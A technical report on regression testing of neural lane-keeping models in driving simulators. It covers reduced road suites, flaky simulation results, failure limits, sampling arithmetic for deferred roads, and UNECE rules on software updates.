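**The failure limit** probably explains the least of the three. Ali writes that SensoDat's exact limit is undocumented, but its creators set it at half of the car outside the lane, which puts the middle of the car roughly at the lane's edge. Ali's limit of 3 metres, in a lane he takes to be 6 metres wide, puts the car in the same position. The two limits are therefore similar relative to the lane, although a 6-metre lane leaves more room for error than a normal one. BeamNG.AI's results also hardly depended on the limit in Güllü and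 colleagues' experiments.

The computer may also affect the results. In Ali's campaigns, DAVE-2 failed about 0.9% of the roads on a Mac and 2.9% on a Windows PC, though Ali describes the results as nearly identical. All seven campaigns with more than 20 failures ran on the PC. No campaign ran on both machines, so the roads could explain the difference, but each machine had roads from all three generators. The difference is much smaller than the gap between 61% and 98%, but still large enough to hide the effect of a model update if a team tests the old version on one computer and the new version on another.

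Running DAVE-2 in BeamNG.tech with the original limit would at least roughly separate the driver's effect from the simulator's. But DAVE-2 would probably need retraining on BeamNG.tech's images, which would change the driver again.

Ali concludes that pass and fail results from one model should not guide the testing of another. His data support this for BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2, where nearly everything changed at once. They are much weaker evidence for a team that keeps its simulator, failure limit and computer and changes only its network's weights.

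### The argument against reusing test scenarios

Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) argue more generally, in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, that a good test for one version of a system may be useless for the next. They define a good test as one in which a correct system comes close to the limits of safe behaviour and a faulty one crosses them, so whether a test is good depends on the system.

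In one example, a car moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. Developers correct the fault and rerun the test. The updated car classifies the gap as too small and stays in its lane, so it passes without changing lanes. It might still come too close when changing lanes in other traffic, but this test can no longer detect that fault.

Hauer and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on three configurations of a lane-changing system. System A plans to keep a time gap of 0.5 seconds to other cars, which turns out to be too short. System B increases the gap to 1.2 seconds. System C is system B with a gentler speed controller, which makes the ride smoother but slows the car's reactions.

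For each system, a genetic algorithm searched for the most dangerous lane change behind another car. It varied five values, such as the speeds of the two cars and when the lane change began, and ran 400 simulations. The researchers then tried each system's worst scenario on the other two systems. The table shows how many metres remained before the car violated the required safety distance. A negative number means a violation.

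| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scenario for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Worst scenario for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Worst scenario for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

System A violates the safety distance by 14 metres in its own worst scenario, but passes the scenarios found for B and C. A team that tested A only with those two scenarios would have missed a serious fault, even though the systems differ by just one or two settings.

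However, reuse works in the order in which the researchers created the systems. The old scenarios for A and B both reveal the fault in C, with violations of about 3 metres compared with 4.2 for the new scenario. The counterexample arises only if the update goes in the other direction, for instance if developers start with system B and shorten the time gap to make the car less hesitant. That change is realistic, but the experiment shows only that reuse can fail, not that it usually does. The experiment also reuses one scenario at a time, and a suite of thousands might well contain another that reveals the fault.

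Hauer and colleagues claim that the quality of a reused test is unknown unless an engineer has a reason to trust it. They don't claim that tests can never be reused.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to lane-keeping on empty roads. A car can avoid changing lanes but has to follow the bends, so a road test always exercises the steering. The other part does apply, because a bend that was hard for the old model can be easy for the new one, or the reverse.

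They recommend reusing the description of a scenario type, with a range for each value, and searching for new dangerous cases for every version. For lane-keeping, this would mean running a road generator again with the new model. This is a good way to find failures, but the team would also have to drive the failing roads with the old model to learn which failures are new.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) combines the two steps by searching directly for situations in which two versions behave differently. For example, a car should slow down when visibility gets worse, so the search looks for scenes in which one version follows this rule much less closely than the other. The same method could work for roads if the search maximised the difference in cross-track error between the versions. Both versions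 would have to drive each candidate road, so the search would take about twice as much simulation time per road as an ordinary one.

### Do small updates change less?

Replacing DAVE-2 with Chauffeur is a far more drastic change than a routine update. A network retrained on mostly the same data would plausibly drive more like the old version and share more of its failures. If so, old test results are more useful after a routine update than the comparison of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur suggests.

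But a small change to the software or training data does not guarantee a small change in driving. The systems in Munich differed by one setting at a time, yet they had different worst scenarios. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing methods for robots and vehicles, notes that ordinary regression testing assumes the effects of a change stay local, which isn't the case in autonomous systems.

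The closest experiment on successive versions of one model is *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for learned planners, which choose a car's path through traffic. It compares the starting version of a planner called PlanTF with the final version from each of 12 training runs that updated it, using open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded drive, without letting the plan move the car. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in simulation, so its mistakes can build up.

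Six of the 12 updated versions looked better than the original in the open-loop test, but all 12 scored worse on all four measures in closed-loop driving. In one run, the average error of the planned path fell by 1.5 metres, but the driving score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454. Where the open-loop error had improved, about 34% of the cases that the original had passed still became failures.

These results suggest that updating a model can do harm even when its architecture stays the same. They also show that a team can't replace road tests with a comparison of predicted and recorded steering. But planning in traffic is a harder task than lane-keeping, and training a model on one new set of situations after another is known to make it forget earlier ones. Retraining on the old and new data together may cause far fewer new failures.

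*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) studied the lane-keeping model DAVE-2 at different levels of training and measured how much retraining improved it. The evaluation used the same tracks before and after retraining, as a regression test should. But the paper lists the small number of tracks as a limitation, and a few tracks can't show how often roads in a large suite change from pass to fail.

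Researchers could test this directly without running the full suite. They could retrain DAVE-2 with some extra data and have both versions drive 5,000 random SensoDat roads, which would take about 31 hours per version in Udacity. If new failures were as common as they were between DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, they would occur on about 37 of these roads. Running the old version a second time would show how many results change without any update. If retraining causes far fewer new failures, the researchers would need more roads to study them, but the low number would itself be good evidence for the reply.

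### Retraining a predictor on new drives

A classifier that predicts failures learns the weaknesses of one driver. Birchler and colleagues tested what happens when the driver changes, using the same roads for BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI. Classifiers trained and tested on BeamNG.AI had an average score of 67.9%, while those trained on Driver.AI's results scored 41% on BeamNG.AI. In the other direction, the score fell only from 49.1% to 47.8%, but it had little room to fall because even classifiers trained on Driver.AI's results predicted them poorly.

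Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues likewise expect that updating the driver or switching to another simulator could make their predictors less accurate. They write that the predictors would then need retraining or updating, and that a different driver might even change which features are important. They did not test how much accuracy the predictors would lose after an update or how many new drives would restore it.

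A small sample can be enough, since SDC-Scissor did almost as well in its six-hour experiment when it started with only 60 simulated roads. But about 40% of the unfiltered roads in that experiment failed, so 60 roads would have included about 25 failures to learn from.

Failures are much rarer for a network like DAVE-2 in Udacity than for BeamNG.AI. With BeamNG.AI, 39% of random roads failed, so a team would need about 77 roads to collect 30 failures. At DAVE-2's rate of 1.1%, it would need about 2,800 roads, which would take 17 hours. Collecting 30 new failures at the rate seen between DAVE-2 and Chauffeur would take about 4,000 roads and 25 hours.

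A team could learn more from fewer drives by training the predictor to estimate the largest cross-track error on each road instead of a pass or a fail. Under a 3-metre limit, a drive that reaches 2.8 metres and one that never exceeds 0.3 metres both pass, but the first came much closer to failing. The team could also sample more roads where the old model nearly failed, as long as it includes some random ones so that the predictor is also trained on ordinary roads.

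The same predictor could take the old model's driving features as inputs, though Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test this. Ali could test it without new simulations, because DAVE-2 and Chauffeur have both driven all of SensoDat's roads. He could train a predictor on DAVE-2's driving features and Chauffeur's results for a few thousand roads, then check how many of Chauffeur's new failures on the remaining roads it ranks near the top.

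## When does a changed test result mean that the model got worse?

The same driving model can pass a road in one run and fail it in the next, so a change from pass to fail after an update does not by itself show that the model got worse. Testers call such tests flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that about 1% of simple road tests in BeamNG.tech both passed and failed within ten runs. DAVE-2 failed 1.1% of SensoDat's roads, so flaky tests could be nearly as common as failed ones.

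### Why identical tests give different results

When repeated runs of the same test give different results, the neural network is usually not the cause. Amini and colleagues found that the networks they tested gave the same output for the same input. The differences came from the simulator or the exchange of data between the simulator and the driver.

Timing differences between runs can change a test result even when the model is the same. If a camera image reaches the network 0.05 seconds late, a car at 70 km/h travels almost another metre before it starts to steer. The next image then shows the road from a slightly different position, so the network steers differently again. On an easy road the car recovers, but on a road where it only just stays within the limit, the delay can determine whether it passes.

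Physics steps can also change a test result when the model hasn't changed. A simulator calculates the car's motion in small steps of time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that game engines often make each step as long as the previous image took to draw. On a busy computer, the steps get longer and the car's path changes. A fixed step solves this problem, but processors may still do calculations in a different order each time. Computers round after every addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum.

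Rendering also adds variation. Amini and colleagues noticed that BeamNG.tech and CARLA, another widely used simulator, add random noise to every image, which imitates the noise of a real camera but can also change the steering.

To measure the effect of hardware load in CARLA, Chance and colleagues ran six scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each while other programs used up to 95% of the processor and graphics card. The cars followed fixed points without a neural network. The largest spread in position between runs, measured as a standard deviation, was 59 cm, in a scene where a car hit a pedestrian. When they kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the spread stayed under 1 cm in all six scenes. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the effect of heavy load but did not remove it.

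Rare deviations are easy to miss in a small number of runs. In a preliminary test by the same researchers, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three differed by more than 10 cm. Ten runs would have had only a 3% chance of including any of those three.

If a simulator does not reset properly between tests, running the roads in a different order could change the results even when the model is the same. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports this fault in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, which reset properly only when its environment was restarted between scenarios.

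### How often results change

Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of driver and simulator. They generated 1,000 random tests for each, or 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. In one combination, BeamNG.AI drove alone on the simple, single-lane roads of the SBFT tool competition. The other four used a small town with an intersection and other vehicles. The table shows how many tests passed the lane-keeping requirement in some runs and failed it in others.

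| Driver | Simulator | Setting | Unstable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI | BeamNG.tech | Empty road | 0.9% |
| BeamNG.AI | BeamNG.tech | Town with traffic | 67% |
| CARLA's built-in driver | CARLA | Town with traffic | 6% |
| Pylot, several networks plus a classical controller | CARLA | Town with traffic | 1.2% |
| Transfuser, one network from sensors to steering | CARLA | Town with traffic | 40% |

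The first row is closest to SensoDat because both use the same driver and simulator, without traffic. While building the dataset for SDC-Scissor, Birchler and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of their road tests were unstable, depending on how they defined a failure. Both figures are probably too low, because a road that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of giving ten identical results.

DAVE-2, like Transfuser, is a single network from camera to steering, so Transfuser's 40% is a concern for DAVE-2 too. Amini and colleagues suggest that small differences between images affect such a network directly, while Pylot's controller can smooth them out. But Osikowicz and colleagues got much steadier lane-keeping from a later version, TransFuser++. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of violations, mostly collisions with other vehicles, varied between runs in 40 scenarios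 (31%). Their published averages imply that the number of times the car left its lane varied in only one of those 40. Nobody seems to have published how often repeated runs of DAVE-2 in Udacity give different results.

Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive and got exactly the same paths every time. This makes debugging easier, but repeating a test may not show how close the result was. A car that always reaches 2.99 metres from the lane centre under a 3-metre limit will pass every time. A team could instead move the starting position by a few centimetres between runs.

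Birchler and colleagues discarded their unstable tests, which makes a dataset cleaner but may remove roads that the driver barely managed. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared. The rest showed physically possible driving, so they advise against discarding unstable results.

Birchler and colleagues also invite other researchers to rerun SensoDat's roads and compare the results. A rerun would show how many of the dataset's 12,654 failures are stable.

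### A road that fails 10% of the time

Suppose a road fails in 10% of runs under both the old and new versions. With one run of each, the chance that the old version passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The chance of the opposite result, a false fix, is also 9%. A suite of 100 such roads would show about nine new failures and nine fixes, even though no road's failure rate had changed.

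Repeated runs reduce the error. If a team runs each version three times and goes by the majority, the chance that a version fails at least two runs is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. For a false new failure, the old version must also pass by majority, so the chance is 0.972 × 0.028 = 2.7%. The last column of the table shows how often the same rule reports a new failure when the update really has raised the failure rate from 10% to 40%.

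| Runs of each version | False new failure, 10% under both | New failure reported, 10% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 31% |

Voting almost eliminates the false alarms, but it also hides a fourfold increase in failures, because the new version still passes most of the time. Comparing failure rates avoids this problem but takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about 32 runs of each version. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs of each.

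The comparison must also use the same number of runs and the same scoring rule for both versions. In the town with traffic, Amini and colleagues found 240 lane-keeping failures with BeamNG.AI when they ran each random test once, and 669 when they ran each test ten times and counted the worst result. A team that compared the worst of ten new runs with a single old run would see a large decline even if the model were the same.

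The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how many of the differences between DAVE-2 and Chauffeur could be due to chance. Suppose 0.9% of the 27,771 roads, or about 250, were unstable. A road that fails half the time has the highest chance of a false new failure, 25%, so these roads would produce at most about 62. Chauffeur had 206 new failures, so chance would not explain most of them. But if a small update led to only 30 new failures, chance could explain all of them.

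A team can check whether chance could explain the changed results, without running any road more than once per model, by comparing the number of new failures with the number of apparent fixes. If only chance is at work, the two should be about equal. Chauffeur failed 206 roads that DAVE-2 had passed, and passed 170 that DAVE-2 had failed. If each changed road were equally likely to go either way, a gap this large would occur about once in 15 comparisons, so the evidence that Chauffeur is worse overall is weak. The check works only if the team reruns old failures as well as old passes, and it cannot distinguish chance from an update that fixes 50 roads and breaks 50 others.

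### How repetition uses up the time saved

Running all of SensoDat's roads once with DAVE-2 in Udacity takes 195 hours, and running a fifth of them takes about 39. Running this smaller suite three times takes 117 hours, and running it five times takes as long as running every road once. If the old version's results also come from a single run, the old version has to be run repeatedly too.

Repeating only the roads whose results changed takes much less time. For 50 such roads, ten more runs of each version would take about six hours. The team should base its decision on these new runs alone, because it picked the roads for their unusual first results. This approach would still miss roads where the new version passed its first run by chance, so it also makes sense to repeat roads where the car came close to the limit.

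Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which tests need repeating, using a description of the scenario and its scores from one run. The classifiers predicted variation in the scores, not changes between pass and fail, and reached F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three of the town settings. Using them to decide when to stop repeating a test cut the number of simulations from 7,391 to 3,631 for Pylot and from 5,323 to 4,420 for CARLA's built-in driver, but raised it slightly for BeamNG.AI. The researchers expect a classifier to work only for the driver and simulator it was trained on, so a model change might mean training a new one.

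Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before relying on a simulator. With 22-second road tests, this takes less than two hours. But if only 0.9% of roads are unstable, a random sample of 30 has a 76% chance of containing none. Roads with a large cross-track error would make a better sample.

### Failure limits and near misses

Whether a drive passes depends on which side of the limit it falls, regardless of how much the driving changed. The table shows the maximum cross-track error, in metres, on three invented roads.

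| Road | Old version | New version | Result with a 3-metre limit | Result with a 2.5-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.95 | 3.05 | New failure | Both fail |
| Q | 1.00 | 2.60 | Both pass | New failure |
| R | 0.40 | 0.50 | Both pass | Both pass |

With a 3-metre limit, the only new failure is on road P, where the car went just 10 cm further out than before. The result on road Q doesn't change, although the decline there was much larger. With a 2.5-metre limit, the same drives produce a new failure only on road Q.

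Whether a difference in error shows that the model got worse depends on how much the error varies between runs. Suppose the table shows average errors, and the standard deviation between runs is 10 cm. On road P, the old version then fails 31% of the time and the new one 69%, so single runs often mislead. On road Q, the increase is 16 times the standard deviation, so one run of each version is enough to detect it.

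Continuous scores vary more often than pass/fail verdicts. Amini and colleagues tested 1,000 empty roads, and the verdict changed on only nine of them. The score varied on 128 roads by more than 5% of the largest variation on any road, and on six of those by more than 40%. A team should therefore first measure the normal variation by running the old version several times on a sample of roads.

Maximum cross-track error has other weaknesses. If the simulator stops as soon as the car reaches the limit, a slight failure and a severe one get almost the same value. A car may move away from the centre line to take a bend smoothly, and this isn't necessarily worse driving. A continuous measure is also likely to be less useful for BeamNG.AI, which tends to keep sliding once it is well off the road, than for a slower driver that drifts gradually.

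### Do people see the same failures?

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The participants watched drives from the simulators BeamNG.tech and CARLA on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. For each view, they saw a warm-up drive, then rated one drive without obstacles and one with them.

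Participants rated passing drives as significantly safer than failing ones, so the out-of-bounds rule broadly matched their judgement. They rated failing drives as much less safe when there were obstacles, but obstacles made no significant difference to their ratings of passing drives. The rule counts an out-of-bounds failure the same with or without obstacles, even if the car also hits something.

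People also felt safer when they could control the car's speed, which has little to do with how well it steers. The headset made no significant difference.

A car can also pass a test while driving in an obviously dangerous way. The paper shows one car that stays in its lane but ignores a red light, and another that drives over a sharp speed bump at 50 km/h. SensoDat's empty roads have no traffic lights or speed bumps, so the out-of-bounds rule suits them better than it suits town roads.

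The study used only three generated roads, and most participants had a background in computer science. It also did not test whether people notice when a new version drives slightly worse than the old one. However, it mentions earlier work in which people's ratings of driving quality correlated with measures of the car's sideways position, which is a reason to track cross-track error even on roads that both versions pass.

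### Comparing two simulators

A new failure may also come from a peculiarity of one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in more than one simulator and searching for failures that occur in all of them. Such failures should be more reliable evidence of a real fault, but every test then takes at least two runs. A simulator with simple physics may also be unable to reproduce a skid, so counting only shared failures could exclude real ones.

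To save time, SimFusion instead runs some scenarios in a fast simulator and the rest in a slower, more accurate one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested this method on two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and react to a car cutting in, with CARLA as the accurate simulator. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway, with BeamNG.tech as the accurate simulator. The fast simulators gave the driving system exact positions instead of sensor data, used simpler models of the car's motion, and ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the accurate ones.

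The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios with Autoware Mini and 62.3% with FrenetiX, but nearly all of the matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators.

These agreement rates are no better than chance. The paper's failure percentages imply that, with Autoware Mini, one simulator reported failures in about 15% of scenarios and the other in about 9%. If their results were unrelated, the two simulators would still agree 79% of the time. The same calculation gives 64% for FrenetiX. This estimate is tentative because the paper's figures for passes do not fit its overall agreement rates, but it suggests that a pass or failure in one simulator is very weak evidence on its own.

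SimFusion therefore trains a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the fast simulator and the accurate one will agree. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the accurate one. A genetic algorithm then uses the results to create harder scenarios. The table gives the average number of failures that the accurate simulator confirmed in each search. The surrogate method replaces some accurate runs with predictions of how dangerous a scenario will be.

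| | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Accurate simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate method | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |
| Reduction in accurate runs with SimFusion | 33% | 32% | 23% |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as accurate simulation alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It used 31% fewer accurate simulation runs than testing with accurate simulation alone. But with Autoware Mini, it found only 17% more failures than choosing a simulator at random, and with FrenetiX, only 22% more. Much of its lead over accurate simulation alone therefore seems to come from having a fast simulator, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier.

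Collecting the training data also takes 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spreading that time over six searches raises the time per failure in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate method's 99. With a single three-hour search, it would rise to about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for accurate simulation alone. If every model change required new training data, a team that searched only once per version would save no time.

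SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the less accurate simulator and reran them in the accurate one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario. Missing some failures is acceptable when a team is searching for as many as possible, but not when it wants to know whether the system still passes on a particular road.

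None of these scenarios tests lane-keeping on empty roads, where the simulators may agree more often. BeamNG.AI's pass rate in BeamNG.tech differs greatly from DAVE-2's in Udacity, but this doesn't show how much the simulators disagree, because the driver changed too. Regression testing wouldn't require the simulators to agree on which roads fail. A simulator that takes less compute would be useful if an update raised cross-track error on the same roads as in the more accurate simulator, even if the car never reached the limit. Researchers could check this by driving a few hundred roads with two versions of one network in both simulators.

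## When is the reduced suite enough, and when should every road be run?

A reduced suite is enough to reject an update, but not to show that it is ready for release. If a new driving model fails on roads that the old one handled, the team can send it back without running the deferred 90% of the roads. If the model passes, it may still fail on some of those deferred roads. A sensible plan is to run the reduced suite after every update, check a random sample of deferred roads whenever the model passes, and run the full suite before a release.

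### Hours over several updates

Ali puts a full run of SensoDat at more than 100 hours and the saving from a reduced suite at roughly 90 hours per update. The team must first drive every road once, because the method needs driving features. After n further updates, the total is about 100 + 10n hours with the reduced suite, compared with about 100 + 100n hours if the team always runs the full suite.

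| Updates after the first version | Full suite every time | Reduced suite | Reduced suite, if its roads take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 h | 110 h | 120 h |
| 2 | 300 h | 120 h | 140 h |
| 5 | 600 h | 150 h | 200 h |
| 10 | 1,100 h | 200 h | 300 h |

Most teams would run the first version in full anyway, to have results to compare later versions with, so the reduced suite saves time from the first update. If a team makes the first run only to collect driving features, those 100 hours count as extra time, and the reduced suite saves time overall from the second update, when the total is 120 hours instead of 200.

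Ali's own timings add up to 195 hours for a full run, so all these figures could be nearly twice as high. The reduced suite would then take about 18.5 hours instead of 10, too long to run overnight on one machine.

The 90 hours are also correct only if the selected roads take as long to run as the average road, because Ali applies the 89% reduction in roads directly to the running time. The selected roads may well take longer, because the method in his thesis prefers roads that contain many of the sections it needs to cover, and such roads are probably long. Even if they took three times as long as average, each update would still save 70 hours (last column of the table), so the conclusion would not change. A team can check the running time before its first update by adding up the recorded times of the selected roads.

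Grouping the road sections also takes computing time and memory. Ali notes that the memory required grows with the square of the number of sections, because the program stores a distance for every pair. He grouped each campaign separately, which keeps the number of pairs small. If all 32,580 roads had five sections each, divided equally among straights, left curves and right curves, there would be about 4.4 billion pairs of the same type. At eight bytes each, storing their distances would take 35 gigabytes. A team that wants to group the whole suite at once may need a larger machine or a different algorithm.

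### A procedure in stages

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reduced suite with the new model and compare each result with the old model's.
2. If there are new failures, repeat those roads to confirm them. If they persist, repair the model and return to step 1.
3. If there are none, run a random sample of the deferred roads. Treat any new failure there as in step 2.
4. Before a release, run all the roads that this version has not yet driven.

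Ali and colleagues suggest that a team could run the selected roads first, fix the failures found there and then run the rest, depending on its resources and development strategy. The other parts of the procedure are inferences. Comparing results with the old model's helps to separate new failures from old ones, and repeating failed roads helps to separate them from chance failures. The random sample and the full run before a release are included because the reduced suites missed so many failures.

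Without the comparison in step 1, a team would reject even an unchanged DAVE-2 model, because its reduced suites contained 243 roads that the model had already failed. Old failures matter for the separate decision of whether the product is good enough to release.

The random sample in step 3 also protects against gradually overfitting to the reduced suite. A team that keeps using the same reduced suite will keep the models that pass it and discard the others, and may add the failing roads to the training data. After several updates, the model may drive the 3,095 selected roads better than comparable roads that weren't selected, so passing them becomes weaker evidence about the rest of the full suite. A new random sample for each version avoids this, as long as the team doesn't know in advance which roads it will contain.

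The extra steps take much less time than running every road after each update. If a full run takes 100 hours, a sample of 870 roads takes 2.7 hours. A team that makes five updates and releases only the fifth needs 100 hours for the first version, about 51 for the four intermediate updates and 100 for the release, or about 250 in total. Running every road for all six versions would take 600 hours, and using only the reduced suite after the first full run would take 150.

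### How large should the sample be?

The DAVE-2 experiment left 29,485 roads out of the reduced suites, and 102 of them had failed. That is one road in 289. The chance that a random sample of 300 deferred roads contains none of the 102 is about

(1 − 102/29,485)³⁰⁰ = 0.35

A team that ran 300 deferred roads would therefore miss all the failures about 35% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to run about 870.

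These 102 failures are ones that DAVE-2 itself had produced, so a team would already know about them. They are still a reasonable guide to how many failures might remain after a large change. When Ali used DAVE-2's drives to choose roads for Chauffeur, the suites left out 113 of Chauffeur's failures among 25,623 deferred roads, or one in 227. A small update might cause far fewer, and the sample then becomes much less useful:

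| Failing roads among the 29,485 | Chance that 300 roads include at least one | Chance that 870 roads include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 65% | 95% |
| 30 | 26% | 59% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% |

If ten of the deferred roads would fail, the team would have to run about 7,600 deferred roads for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. That would take around 23 hours, more than twice as long as the reduced suite. If only one would fail, the team would have to run 95% of the deferred roads for the same chance, so it might as well run them all.

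A team could instead run the deferred roads in order of Ali and colleagues' score. This would probably find failures sooner, because the hardest roads come first, but the results would not show how common failures are among all the deferred roads. If the team has time for 1,500 roads, it could run 870 chosen at random for the estimate, then the 630 highest-scoring roads that remain.

### What a sample without failures establishes

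If 102 or more of the deferred roads failed, a random sample of 870 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures. A sample of that size with no failures is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 100 deferred roads fail. For a sample of 300 with no failures, the limit is about 290 roads. By a common rule of thumb, the failure rate is probably below 3/n after n tests without a failure, which gives nearly the same limits.

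A sample of 870 roads with no failures doesn't show that the remaining roads are safe. Ninety failing roads would still be compatible with that result, and all of them could share one kind of bend that the car can't take. The result also applies only to roads like those in the suite, driven in the same simulator under the same failure limit.

The calculation assumes that the team chooses the sample size beforehand and accepts the result. Suppose 102 deferred roads fail, and a team draws samples of 300 until one contains no failures. Each sample has a 35% chance of containing no failures, so the team has a 73% chance of getting such a sample within three attempts. It should count the failures from every sample it draws.

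After a repair, the team needs a new sample. Rerunning the old one shows whether the repair worked on those roads, but they no longer represent the rest because the team chose the repair based on them. Clean samples from earlier versions can't simply be added up. Ten samples of 870 would cover about a quarter of the deferred roads, but each would have tested a different model.

### When to record new driving features

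Ali and colleagues recommend giving old driving features less weight after a major model change but don't say when a team should replace them.

Ali's comparison of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur suggests that new recordings improve a reduced suite only slightly. Suites based on Chauffeur's own drives contained 16 more of its 316 failures than suites based on DAVE-2's drives. Recording Chauffeur's drives required a full run, which would have found all 316 failures directly.

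Running the full suite just to refresh the driving features therefore makes little sense. A team can refresh them without extra simulation by saving the recordings from each full pre-release run, then regrouping the roads for the next series of updates.

An earlier full run is worthwhile if there are signs that the old features no longer describe the new model, such as unusually many failures in the sample of deferred roads. At the rate in the DAVE-2 experiment, 870 roads should contain about three failures. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the reduced suite would probably be missing more failures than before.

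The team can also compare the old and new models' recorded cross-track errors on the nearly 4,000 roads that the new model has driven by the end of step 3. The old features are still useful if mostly the same roads are difficult for both models, but not if the order of difficulty has changed completely. The random sample is better for this comparison than the reduced suite, which contains an unusually large share of difficult roads. Nobody seems to have tested how similar the two orders must be for the old features to remain useful.

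A change of simulator or a large change in speed also justifies a full run, because either can affect all the driving features.

Updating only some of the recordings can cause errors. Suppose the new model drives faster and its speed varies twice as much on every road. If the team replaces the recordings for the reduced suite and keeps the old ones elsewhere, the updated roads will look harder only because a different model drove them. The method would then separate roads by the age of their recordings. The same problem arises when a team adds new roads that only the latest model has driven. Rescaling each model's recordings separately would help only if each model had driven a similar mix of roads.

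### What the UN regulations require after a software change

In many countries, a carmaker needs type approval, official confirmation that a type of vehicle meets the rules. Several of these rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The rules regulate the product that reaches customers, so a team can choose how to test experimental versions internally.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates of all kinds. A manufacturer must have a process for assessing whether an update means that earlier "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". It must also record which functions each update may affect and confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. These requirements don't specify how many tests the manufacturer must repeat.

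Retraining a network falls under these rules even if no code changes. The definitions, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, count both data and instructions as software, and a network's weights are data. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. VCA, the British approval authority, describes the regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so much of the assessment concerns the manufacturer's processes.

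UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Some systems that only steer fall under an older regulation, No 79. When a manufacturer modifies an approved vehicle type, it must notify the approval authority. The authority can extend the approval without more tests, require further tests or checks, or decide that the vehicle needs a new approval. The authority therefore decides whether partial retesting is enough, and the regulation does not set a minimum share of tests to repeat when the software changes.

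It comes closest to encouraging partial retesting in a clause on separate approvals for different software versions, for example when cars already on the road receive different software from new ones. In such cases, the manufacturer and the authority should avoid duplicating tests where possible. The clause concerns tests whose results still apply, and it doesn't establish that an old driving model's results still apply to a retrained one.

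Simulation is optional under Regulation No 171. A manufacturer that uses it must provide an assessment of how credible its simulations are, including how well they match physical tests. The authority then examines the results and how well they cover the system's boundaries, which are the conditions in which the manufacturer says the system can assist the driver. Neither the full SensoDat suite nor a reduced suite that covers every group of its road sections would meet that standard by itself, because all of SensoDat's roads are flat, dry and empty. The regulation also requires track tests, public-road tests and monitoring after the vehicles are in use.

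The authority must also check that the manufacturer's validation plan is suitable and that the manufacturer has completed it. If the plan requires a full run before each release, stopping after the reduced suite leaves it unfinished. If the plan instead sets out staged testing, with conditions for moving from one stage to the next, the authority can judge whether the stages and conditions are adequate. A team would do well to record which roads it ran and deferred for each version, and the random seed that produced the sample, so that others can check that it didn't choose the sample to get a good result.

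GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to bring the software rules in No 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, and No 171 into line with No 156. The plan would also add the wording on avoiding duplicate tests to a series of regulations. As summarised there, the proposal contains no rule for deciding which simulated tests to repeat. The United Kingdom introduced it, along with amendments to it, to the responsible UN working party in September 2026, and the working party asked its secretariat to issue those amendments as an official document at the next session.

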